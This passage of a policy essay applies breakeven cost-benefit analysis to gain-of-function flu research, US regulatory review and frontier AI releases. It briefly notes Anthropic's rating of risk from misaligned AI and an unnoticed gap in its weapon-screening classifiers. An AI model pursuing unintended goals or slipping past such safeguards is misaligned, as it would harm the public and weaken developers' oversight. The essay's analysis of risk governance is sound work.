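| Fouchier, low | 1 in 400 billion | 0.00004 | $600 |

Almost any useful result would justify the work if Fouchier's figures are right, but on his opponents' lowest figure, one laboratory would have to produce annual benefits worth six times the 2016 budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the main American funder of such research. Many economists would value each foreign death at less than $14.2 million, which would lower the breakeven benefit in every row but do little to narrow the gap between the two sides.

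If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that Fouchier's calculation is wrong, the expected toll is about 1.7 deaths and the breakeven benefit is $24 million. Even someone almost entirely convinced by his calculation should therefore require a benefit at least 40 times larger than it implies.

The main benefit of the research would be to prevent natural pandemics, so its risks and benefits can also be compared without converting them to money. Fouchier notes that natural flu pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, which is a yearly chance of 3.3%. If a laboratory pandemic would be as bad as a natural one, the number of deaths cancels out. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, a year of work in one laboratory must then remove between 0.3% and 3% of one year's natural risk to break even. A lasting discovery could reach even the higher figure by cutting each year's risk by 0.1% for 30 years.

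The research is harder to justify than this suggests, because a virus with a death rate anywhere near H5N1's would be far worse than any flu pandemic on record, and the required reduction in natural risk rises in proportion. The experiments also may not reduce that risk at all. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that no one has ever identified a pandemic flu strain before the pandemic began. The strain that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one mutation that officials treated as a warning sign, so the mutation's absence could have falsely reassured them.

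### Relative risk in place of absolute risk

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm near Washington, for an independent assessment led by Rocco Casagrande. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* put the contract at $1.1 million.

NIH wanted a measure of the absolute risk of an accident, but Gryphon could not provide one. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) later explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that most accidents begin with human error. In their model, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. They found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories, so they had to borrow error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The United States did not even know how many high-containment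 laboratories it had.

Gryphon instead measured how much an alteration raises the risk compared with work on the natural strain. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, multiplied three quantities: the chance of an infection outside containment, the chance that the outbreak escapes local control, and the harm from a global outbreak. Dividing the result for the altered strain by the result for the natural one gives

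*relative risk = ratio of infection chances × ratio of escape chances × ratio of deaths*

Workers overfill test tubes about equally often whatever the tubes contain, so the ratio of error rates is usually close to 1 and the unknown error rate cancels out. For example, altering a recent seasonal flu strain so that people's immune systems no longer recognise it makes an escape two to three times as likely and could multiply global deaths by ten, which would make the risk 20 to 30 times as high.

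This was enough to show which experiments deserved the most attention. Making bird flu more contagious among people raises the risk greatly, because natural strains spread too poorly to cause a pandemic, while making a pandemic strain more contagious adds little. The method also helps choose safeguards. Gryphon estimated that infections were about a tenth as likely in work with pandemic flu at biosafety level 3 as in work with seasonal flu at level 2. If moving the altered seasonal strain to level 3 had the same effect, its risk would be only two to three times that of the natural strain at level 2.

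Relative risk alone can't determine whether an experiment is worth doing, because the breakeven benefit depends on the absolute risk. Suppose an alteration makes a strain 25 times as dangerous. If work with the natural strain has an expected toll of 0.001 deaths a year, the alteration adds 0.024 deaths a year, and the experiment must produce benefits worth about $340,000 a year to break even. If the natural strain's expected toll is ten deaths a year, the alteration adds 240, and the benefits must be worth about $3.4 billion a year.

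How dangerous an altered virus seems also depends on which natural strain it is compared with. Gryphon's draft used the 1918 pandemic flu, partly because few people were proposing to stop work on that virus, so its risk seemed a reasonable upper limit. But exposure to the related 2009 strain had left many people partly immune to the 1918 virus. After Gryphon allowed for this, the 1957 pandemic strain became the most dangerous natural one. It would cause over 100 times as many cases as the 1918 strain while being about a tenth as deadly, which makes it roughly ten times worse. An altered virus that looks alarming because it is five times as dangerous as the 1918 strain would therefore be only about half as dangerous as the 1957 strain.

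Casagrande told the National Academies in February 2016 that nobody could properly interpret relative or absolute figures without an agreed limit for work on natural strains. He thought much of the dispute was about what baseline risk was acceptable. He may have overstated this, since Fouchier and his critics would have disagreed about the size of the risk even if they had agreed on a limit.

Gryphon did include a rough absolute estimate. It knew of no infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years, but supposed that three had gone unreported, which would mean a pandemic every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, objected that such long intervals can make dangerous work seem safe. He used Gryphon's numbers, with a death rate of 5%, to calculate 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year for bird flu that spreads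 through the air between mammals. The breakeven benefit is then about $233 million per laboratory-year. This is between the figures from the two sides of the earlier dispute, but it depends on the three infections that Gryphon assumed.

### A threshold for theft

US health agencies have also used breakeven analysis for deliberate attacks, as the Food and Drug Administration did for its 2016 rule on the intentional contamination of food. NIH's assessment contains a similar calculation for theft from a laboratory, although it compares one risk with another rather than a benefit with a cost.

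Gryphon could not predict how often someone would steal a virus or an infected animal and secretly infect a member of the public. It therefore calculated that this would be as dangerous as accidents if it happened once every 50 to 200 years. The threshold is so low because laboratories monitor and isolate their own workers, while a person infected in secret could spread the virus before anyone noticed.

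This figure could be compared with a record of similar incidents, unlike the interval between terrorist bombings that a security rule must prevent. Casagrande judged from that record that security deserved as much attention as safety. The exact threshold is uncertain because it depends on the same poor accident data, but the conclusion requires only that such thefts could happen a few times in a century or two.

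### From case-by-case review to a ban

The government had asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to propose a way of evaluating these experiments. In its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*, finalised in May 2016, the board called for extra review of a narrow class of research that was likely to produce a pathogen both highly contagious and highly virulent. Reviewers would approve a project only if its benefits justified its risks and no safer method could answer the same question. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had derived a similar test from the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 principles for experiments on people.

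The board set no numerical limit on risk, but it recommended a national database of accidents and near misses, which could eventually have supplied the missing probabilities. Ritterson and Casagrande complained that the White House left the database out of its January 2017 guidance. In December 2017, HHS adopted a review process based on that guidance, and NIH ended the pause.

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy that combined the review of enhanced pandemic pathogens with older rules on research that others could misuse. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy within 120 days.

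The replacement took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more contagious, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If a project might fall under the ban, an independent board reviews its risks and benefits and recommends whether to fund it, normally within 90 days. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

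The suspension that began in 2025 continues until agencies issue their guidance and set up the reviews, with deadlines from October 2026 to January 2027. About 40 projects therefore remained on hold, roughly half of them related to tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the controversy. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so the case for stopping this work is much weaker than it is for work on contagious bird flu.

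A ban on a whole class of research makes sense if the breakeven benefit is implausibly high for every project in it. That might be true of the experiments Lipsitch and Inglesby had in mind, but it is much less likely to be true of all research that alters a pathogen's resistance to drugs, since developers of new drugs need to know how resistance arises. The wording about serious harm may exclude the safer projects, but the policy doesn't say how probable the harm must be. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if it is possible but "highly unlikely". If reviewers applied that standard to pandemics, they might ignore a one-in-10,000 chance of killing 17 million people.

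Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it would discourage infectious disease research in general. Specialists interviewed in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) worried that it would weaken preparation for outbreaks.

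### What carries over to a model release

Relative risk appeals to AI developers for the same reason it appealed to Gryphon. Nobody knows how many people would try to start a pandemic, but if a new model doesn't change that number, the number cancels out when the risk with the model is divided by the risk without it. A developer can then test how much the model improves a would-be attacker's chances of success. This ratio helps developers decide which models need stronger safeguards, but they still need an absolute estimate of the risk to decide whether the benefits of release outweigh it.

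The baseline for comparison also has to stay fixed. If each model is twice as dangerous as the one before, ten releases raise the risk about a thousandfold, even though each release only doubles it. The baseline did shift in flu research. Gryphon concluded that new flu studies added little risk from misuse of their findings, because other scientists had already published the methods. That fairly described the added risk in 2016, but it didn't show that the earlier publications had been harmless.

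Case-by-case review should be practical for frontier models because companies release few of them, but reviewing them well would be harder than reviewing experiments. A reviewer of an experiment knows which virus the scientists will alter, what they hope to learn and who will take part. A general-purpose model has millions of users with different aims, so reviewers would have to judge its safeguards and form of access instead of its uses. They could still apply the advisory board's second test by asking whether a safer option would achieve the same thing.

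Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that the benefit of a risky experiment is only what it adds beyond the best alternative use of the money. Likewise, the benefit of open weights is only what they add beyond hosted access. Suppose open weights would produce $1 billion of research benefits and hosted access would produce $900 million. A developer choosing between them should count only the extra $100 million. If ten million deaths would be a loss of $142 trillion, the breakeven probability is then about one in 1.4 million, rather than the one in 142,000 that results from counting the whole $1 billion.

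The extra benefit is hard to estimate. Gryphon spent months interviewing researchers and reading their arguments. It found that some experiments were critical for making vaccines while others had substitutes, but it did not assign a monetary value to their benefits. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that unforeseen discoveries are no reason to favor the risky work, because safer research may produce them too.

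Benefits and harms can also depend on the same unknown fact. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that if only a quarter of the viruses altered in ferrets are dangerous to people, the risk is a quarter as large, but three out of four warnings based on those experiments are false. A developer that argues its model is too weak at biology to help an attacker should likewise expect less from it in vaccine research. If the developer assumed low ability when estimating harms and high ability when estimating benefits, or the reverse, the breakeven figure would not describe any actual model.

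## What happens to harms that have no number

An agency that cannot estimate a harm is supposed to describe it in words, but the description doesn't change the net benefit in its summary table. Suppose a rule costs $100 million and prevents $80 million of harm the agency can price, plus some other harm it can't. The table shows a net loss of $20 million, as it would if the other harm were zero.

Regulators sometimes give weight to unquantified harms when they decide on a rule, although critics of cost-benefit analysis are right that the calculation itself counts these harms as zero. The Department of Transportation adopted its rear-view camera rule even though the benefits it could price were smaller than the costs, and courts have upheld rules whose main benefit was not quantified.

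### What the EPA left out

In *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, Sinden examined the 45 cost-benefit analyses that the EPA prepared for its major rules between 2002 and 2015. In 36 of them (80%), the EPA left out benefits for lack of data even though it called them "important", "significant" or "substantial".

The 80% figure is a share of analyses, so it doesn't show how much the missing benefits were worth. It also relies on how the EPA itself described those benefits, and an agency defending a rule has a reason to overstate benefits that nobody can check. Sinden calls the findings preliminary.

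Thirteen of the rules were meant to reduce hazardous air pollutants, but the EPA did not put a dollar value on that reduction in any of them. Virtually all the benefits it did value in dollars came from reducing fine particles, a different pollutant that the same equipment also removes.

In its 2011 rule for power plants, the EPA put a dollar value on one effect of mercury, the IQ points lost by children whose mothers had eaten fish caught recreationally in US waters while pregnant. It left out fish bought in shops, possible heart damage and every toxic pollutant except mercury. The IQ losses came to between $4 million and $6 million a year, and the rule cost $9.6 billion. Side benefits, mainly from reducing fine particles, which the rule did not target, added at least $37 billion. So the rule had either a net cost of nearly $10 billion or a net benefit of more than $27 billion, depending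 on whether the analyst counted the side benefits.

Putting a number on only part of a harm can be worse than leaving the whole harm unquantified. When the Supreme Court considered the EPA's mercury rule in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the agency had estimated benefits of a few million dollars, which covered only a small part of the harm from mercury. Justice Scalia wrote that it would not be rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for "a few dollars in health or environmental benefits". The court ruled that the EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate, but it did not require the agency to put a dollar value on every benefit.

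### What courts require

US courts can strike down an agency's rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". In practice, the agency has to show that it considered the relevant facts and had reasons for its choices. Judges don't usually redo the analysis, and a controversial discount rate can survive if the agency explains it.

*Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) is the best-known case in which a court held an agency to a demanding standard for quantifying costs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had issued a rule letting long-standing shareholders with at least 3% of a company's votes put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. A federal appeals court struck the rule down, partly because the SEC had neither estimated what companies would spend opposing such candidates nor adequately explained why it couldn't. The SEC has a specific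 legal duty to consider economic effects, so the decision does not apply equally to every agency.

The same court was more lenient two years later, in *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had required more investment funds to register and report data, partly to help it prevent another financial crisis. Industry groups complained that it had put no number on this benefit. The judges replied that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". In 2014 they took the same view of a rule on minerals from Congo's war zones, although companies would have to spend $3 billion to $4 billion to start complying and the SEC could not quantify the humanitarian benefits. (They struck down part of that rule on free speech grounds.)

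The cases are easier to reconcile if judges mainly object to gaps that an agency could have filled. An agency can estimate companies' campaign spending from past contests, but it can't estimate the value of preventing the next financial crisis.

Courts sometimes require a regulator to assess the probability of a benefit even when they are lenient about its size. In 2016 a federal judge overturned a decision by a council of financial regulators to supervise the insurer MetLife more strictly. The council had described what might happen if MetLife got into serious trouble but hadn't assessed how likely that was, as its own guidance required. It had also ignored the cost to MetLife. A regulator that described an AI catastrophe in detail without assessing its likelihood could lose in court for a similar reason if it had committed to making that assessment.

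Cost-benefit review would probably not stop a rule on frontier AI. Agencies withdraw only about 6% of rules they send to the White House for review, and reviewers seldom weaken a rule that the president wants. Many cost-benefit analyses are also too superficial to imply any particular change to a rule. Around 30% of rules challenged in court fail, but most of those cases concern procedure or legal authority, not the substance of the cost-benefit analysis. An AI regulator should be able to use standard discount rates and give reasons for its more controversial assumptions.

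That conclusion is tentative, partly because it is unclear which agency would write the rule, how seriously its staff would take the analysis, or how specific Congress's instructions would be. Courts are also deferring less to agencies. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The ruling did not change the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, but it may encourage judges to examine agencies' reasoning more closely. A new president can also change what White House reviewers look for, as happened in 2025.

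### American guidance since 2023

The Biden administration's 2023 revision of Circular A-4 lowered discount rates, let agencies give extra weight to effects on poorer people, and made it easier to count effects abroad. Blomquist (2025), one of the nine experts who had reviewed the draft, compared their comments in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*. Most of them disagreed with important parts of those three changes.

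The panelists were happier with the guidance on unquantified effects, and the five who commented on it broadly approved. One of them, the law professor Cary Coglianese, wanted agencies to list unpriced effects in the summary table or right beside it, where readers would be less likely to miss them. Kenkel, who was not on the panel, objected that the draft's treatment of unpriced effects departed from standard practice.

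President Trump's January 2025 order withdrawing the revision also required agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for every new one, and limited the total cost of new rules. A cost limit doesn't count benefits, quantified or not, so a rule that prevents a catastrophe uses as much of the allowance as a useless rule with the same cost.

In April 2025 the White House extended its review of regulations to agencies that had been largely independent, including the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission. Clark (2025) still told them to include qualitative measures of effects that are hard to quantify, in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*.

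An October 2025 memo applied that allowance much more generously to repeals. *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Shapiro, 2025) explains that the memo cut the review period for deregulation from 90 days to 28, or 14 if the agency considers the old rule plainly unlawful. It also listed benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, such as greater private freedom and the combined effect of many repeals. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that agencies can also cite the uncertainty of the estimates behind the original rule. However, the White House warned agencies not to "eschew quantification when quantification is possible", according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda*.

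Stawasz, in *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis*, argues that an agency counts the same gain twice if it treats freedom as a separate benefit of repealing a rule. If a repeal lets people buy a cheaper car, the analysis already includes the saving. An agency could even create a "liberty" benefit by adopting a rule and then repealing it. People may value having a choice beyond the money it saves them, but an agency that counts this value when it repeals a rule should also count its loss when it adopts one.

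Shapiro expects that, even after the repeals, the memo will leave a later president who favours regulation with little reason to demand careful analysis of strict rules. A president worried about AI could cite an unquantified benefit of "safety" as freely as this one cites freedom.

### The price of cleaner air

In January 2026 several news organisations correctly reported that the EPA would stop putting a money value on deaths from some kinds of air pollution. In its economic analysis of new standards for gas turbines, EPA (2026) said it was "no longer monetizing benefits" from reducing fine particles and ozone, because it believed earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It would still report tons of emissions and might resume monetizing the benefits once it had enough confidence in the models. According to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives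 Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the change covers every proposal from the agency's air office.

The newspaper's headline is slightly overstated. The EPA's press secretary said the agency still considers health benefits (Michigan Public, 2026), and the turbine analysis describes heart and lung disease in words. But it contains no estimate of how many people the pollution will kill, so an official using it has neither a death toll nor a monetary value for those deaths.

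The EPA's criticism of its old method is partly fair. To save time, the agency had often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average value per ton, although a ton does far more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. It also argued that effects are more uncertain where the air already meets national standards.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that outside scientists had repeatedly approved its methods. They also point out that the agency dropped the dollar values for benefits because they were uncertain but kept those for costs, with only six lines on how uncertain the costs were. The second objection is stronger, because a consistent rule about uncertainty would have widened the ranges for both costs and benefits or removed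 both sets of figures.

The turbine analysis contains enough information for a breakeven calculation that the EPA did not publish. One part of the rule allows efficient new turbines to emit more nitrogen oxides, which help to form fine particles and ozone. Under the agency's lower assumption about how many of these turbines companies will build, each year's new turbines save $10.4 million in fuel over their lifetime, after subtracting the extra building cost and discounting at 3%. They also emit an extra 47 tons a year. If they do so for the same 30 years as the fuel savings, the extra pollution, also discounted at 3%, is equivalent to about 920 tons emitted at once. The looser limit therefore breaks even if a ton does about $11,300 of damage, or about $8,900 at a 7% discount rate. Doubling the number of turbines doubles both the savings and the pollution, so the breakeven figure stays the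 same. Readers could compare this figure with research on pollution damage even if the EPA did not trust any single estimate.

The change could affect many other rules. Reductions in fine particles accounted for virtually all the monetized benefits of the thirteen toxic-pollutant rules in Sinden's study, so the analysis of a similar rule today could list costs in dollars but no monetized benefits.

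The law protects some standards from this problem. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards. In 2024 the agency tightened the standard for fine particles, expecting to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. Under Trump it asked a court to strike down the standard, partly because its predecessors had ignored costs. The court refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*).

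### The charge that agencies inflate benefits

The Mercatus Center's *Inflated Benefits in Agencies' Economic Analysis* argues that agencies also overstate benefits by understating uncertainty, using overly cautious models of risk, and counting savings that consumers have chosen to forgo.

Cautious estimates compound when an analyst multiplies them. If each of three inputs is twice its best estimate, the result is eight times the best estimate. The Mercatus Center's main example is again fine particles. Before 2009, the EPA assumed that the risk of death tapered off below the lowest concentrations at which studies had measured harm. From 2009, it assumed that there was no safe level, and reductions below those concentrations then accounted for most of the deaths it expected its rules to prevent. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that several expert panels have supported this assumption, and that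 people lived longer where the air became cleaner. The later evidence favours the EPA's assumption, but the Mercatus Center is right that one modelling choice can produce most of a rule's estimated benefits.

The complaint about consumers is harder to dismiss, but it has little force against a rule to prevent an AI catastrophe. When agencies set efficiency standards for appliances, they count lower energy bills as a benefit to people who would have bought a cheaper, less efficient model. Those buyers may be making a mistake, but they may also be short of cash, about to move house or more interested in some other feature. The Mercatus Center argues that the costs of these rules far outweigh the benefits without the savings on bills. The objection depends on people having chosen the option that the rule takes away, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would not have chosen to take the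 risk.

A broader objection is that an appeal to unquantified harm could justify any rule. A draft of the 2003 Circular A-4 told agencies not to use unquantified effects as "trump cards", especially when measured net benefits overwhelmingly favoured another option. In its *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the Center for Effective Government complained that this wording was vague and seemed to let unpriced benefits count only after an agency had shown a net benefit without them. A federal appeals court set a similar limit in 1991 when it overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, holding that unquantified benefits could tip the balance in close cases but could not produce "a wholesale shift".

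Catastrophic risk makes this objection more serious. If a pandemic would cause a loss of $142 trillion, a rule costing $10 billion a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of a pandemic by one in 14,200. Any official could claim that a favourite rule achieves this, and could use the same argument to justify many more rules. A company can also exaggerate in the other direction by claiming that its model might cure cancer.

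Considering unquantified harms only in close cases would prevent this abuse, but it would also rule out action against any catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate, however large the loss. It makes more sense to require step-by-step evidence, as the RAND workshop suggested for security rules, such as evidence that a rule meant to prevent pandemics stops people from getting usable instructions they could not find elsewhere.

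### Who has to justify what

When the evidence can't settle a question, the result depends on who has to prove their case. An American agency may normally adopt a rule only after "a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs. Until then, the activity the rule would restrict continues. In drug licensing, by contrast, a company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective.

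Thalidomide shows how much this default can matter. West German pharmacies began selling the sedative in 1957. In 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States, but the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety. She did not know that it caused birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but relatively few in the United States, where the company never got permission to sell it. The same default also made American patients wait years for some beta blockers, heart drugs that European doctors were already prescribing.

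The default can reverse a release decision in the same way. In the earlier example, the model would produce $1 billion of benefits, and the breakeven probability is one in 1,000.

| Credible estimates of the added risk | The regulator must justify a restriction | The developer must justify a release |
|---|---|---|
| All below one in 1,000 | Release | Release |
| From one in 100,000 to one in 100 | Release | No release |
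| All above one in 1,000 | No release | No release |

In the middle row, both systems have the same evidence, and neither the regulator nor the developer can show whether the risk is above or below breakeven.

The default is still necessary if we follow Masur and Posner's advice to estimate anyway, because the dispute moves from the probability of catastrophe to how much weight each expert's estimate deserves, and someone has to bear the burden of proving those weights. If the two ends of the range are equally likely, the average probability is about one in 200 and the developer should not release the model. But no evidence shows that they are equally likely. If the lower figure has a 95% chance of being right, the average falls to about one in 2,000 and release is worthwhile.

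The best argument for putting the burden on the developer is that the developer can produce better evidence. It has the model, the test results and the staff who know the safeguards. If it is allowed to release a model unless someone else proves danger, it has less reason to look for problems, and a regulator may never see the ones it finds. A drug company, by contrast, has a reason to pay for trials because it must prove its case.

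The opposing argument is that a developer may never be able to meet the burden of proof, however safe the model is. A trial of 3,000 patients with no deaths can rule out a death rate much above one in 1,000, but a developer cannot run a comparable trial by releasing a model 3,000 times. A law that demanded direct proof that the added risk was below one in 1,000 would amount to a ban, and the public would lose the $1 billion even if the true risk were one in 100,000. A licensing system for frontier models would therefore have to accept indirect evidence, such as tests of what the model can do and attempts to break its safeguards, and decide in advance how much is enough.

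## How frontier releases are decided now

No US agency licenses frontier models, so each developer decides for itself whether its evidence of safety is good enough. The large developers mostly do this under a safety framework, a public document describing which dangers the company looks for and how it will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one since the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul.

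### Capability tests and safeguards

Most frameworks use if-then rules. The company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests new models for it, and adds safeguards if a model has it. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For models past that threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers), vets the users it exempts from them, pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and tightens security around the model weights. A higher threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon.

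A capability test, like Gryphon's relative risk, gives only part of what a breakeven calculation needs, because the added risk also depends on how often people try to cause harm. Suppose a test finds that a model raises a novice's chance of making a working pathogen from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. That same result means an added risk of about one in 110 a year if ten people try each year, but about one in 11,000 a year if one person tries every ten years.

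Older industries set limits on the harm itself, known as risk acceptance criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers instead use capability as a stand-in for risk, which leaves out how many attackers there are and what other tools they could use.

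### Anthropic's move from a fixed limit to weighing benefits

Anthropic's first policy gave no weight to how useful a model was. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises that if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits justify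 the remaining risks.

Under the old policy, the acceptable level of risk was fixed in principle. If Anthropic applies its current test consistently, it can release a model with ten times the risk when the benefits are also ten times as large.

In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its work to date would "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It put no monetary value on the benefits. Most were things it could do because it was a leading AI company, such as advising governments and developing safety methods that rivals could copy. It also mentioned discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofits, and literature-search tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. It weighed these benefits against risks that it rated low and the possibility that it was speeding up other developers, an effect it called "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze".

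An outsider can't check this result, because "low" could cover a very wide range of risk. If a pandemic would cause a loss of $142 trillion, a one-in-100 chance of it means an expected loss of $1.4 trillion, and a one-in-100,000 chance means $1.4 billion. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when it chooses which threats to study, so it probably has some of the numbers readers would need.

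The test also covers everything the company does, so the company can pass it despite a bad release. Suppose Anthropic's work produces $50 billion of benefits and $10 billion of expected harm. A new model that adds $1 billion of benefits and $3 billion of expected harm should not be released, but if it were, the company would still pass, with $51 billion of benefits against $13 billion of expected harm. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy requires only that this analysis cover the model's risks.

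The test is stricter than a breakeven calculation in one respect. Anthropic counted only the benefits it adds beyond those of the industry as a whole, but it assessed its models' risks without subtracting the risk that rivals would pose anyway. The test is more lenient in another respect, because the risk ratings cover only Anthropic's own models and so leave out any harm that results from its effect on rivals.

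Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. In a later system card, the document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher than before, after discovering a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It still concluded that its models passed the cost-benefit test, according to a news report carried by Webull.

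The change in the misalignment rating also shows a danger of judging one model by another. In July Anthropic had rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release with the same rating. Such comparisons save a lot of work, but any mistake in the old rating carries over to the new one.

Ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best tests of whether AI can automate research have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that Anthropic's February judgement on the danger of automated research relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

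Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must also approve. This check is sensible because any developer could make the same argument. The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not request one in August.

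### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Benefits play a smaller part in most other frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues found only limited references to costs and benefits, citing Meta and Anthropic as examples. Meta assesses a model's benefits as well as its risks, although its thresholds lead to blunt outcomes such as "do not release" or "stop development". OpenAI requires particular safety and security standards when a model has a dangerous capability. Google DeepMind uses safety cases for some risks.

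OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If the loss were $200 billion and the benefits of a release were $1 billion, the breakeven probability would be one in 200. OpenAI's test is whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough, but in the framework OpenAI does not specify what probability of severe harm would be low enough.

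None of the four companies appears to have published a breakeven figure, or a maximum probability of catastrophe, for any release. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, which has since rewritten its framework. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company could be more careful in practice than its framework requires.

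### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

Safety cases could supply an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, which is what breakeven analysis most lacks. Some researchers want developers to argue that this probability stays below an agreed level for as long as a model is in use. If the breakeven probability were one in 1,000, a convincing case that the added risk was below one in 10,000 would justify release on the breakeven test without a precise estimate.

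A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause catastrophic harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds once models are capable enough. The developer then has to rely on safeguards, which can fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's classifiers did.

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" from aerospace without most of the method. Aerospace engineers build the case from the first design until the aircraft retires, and the aircraft is safe because of the choices they make along the way. AI developers mostly start the case when the model is finished, so it tends to show only that testing found nothing wrong. They have a partial excuse, because they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. But they choose the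 training data, so a case could begin with what they removed from it.

Ziosi and colleagues add that a safety case can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of, so a well-argued one may give false comfort.

### Three recent decisions

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic described the model as a "striking leap" over its predecessor on many tests. In its risk report, the company called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

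Anthropic later released a stronger model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws in software. Anthropic said it split the release this way because of the model's "powerful capabilities".

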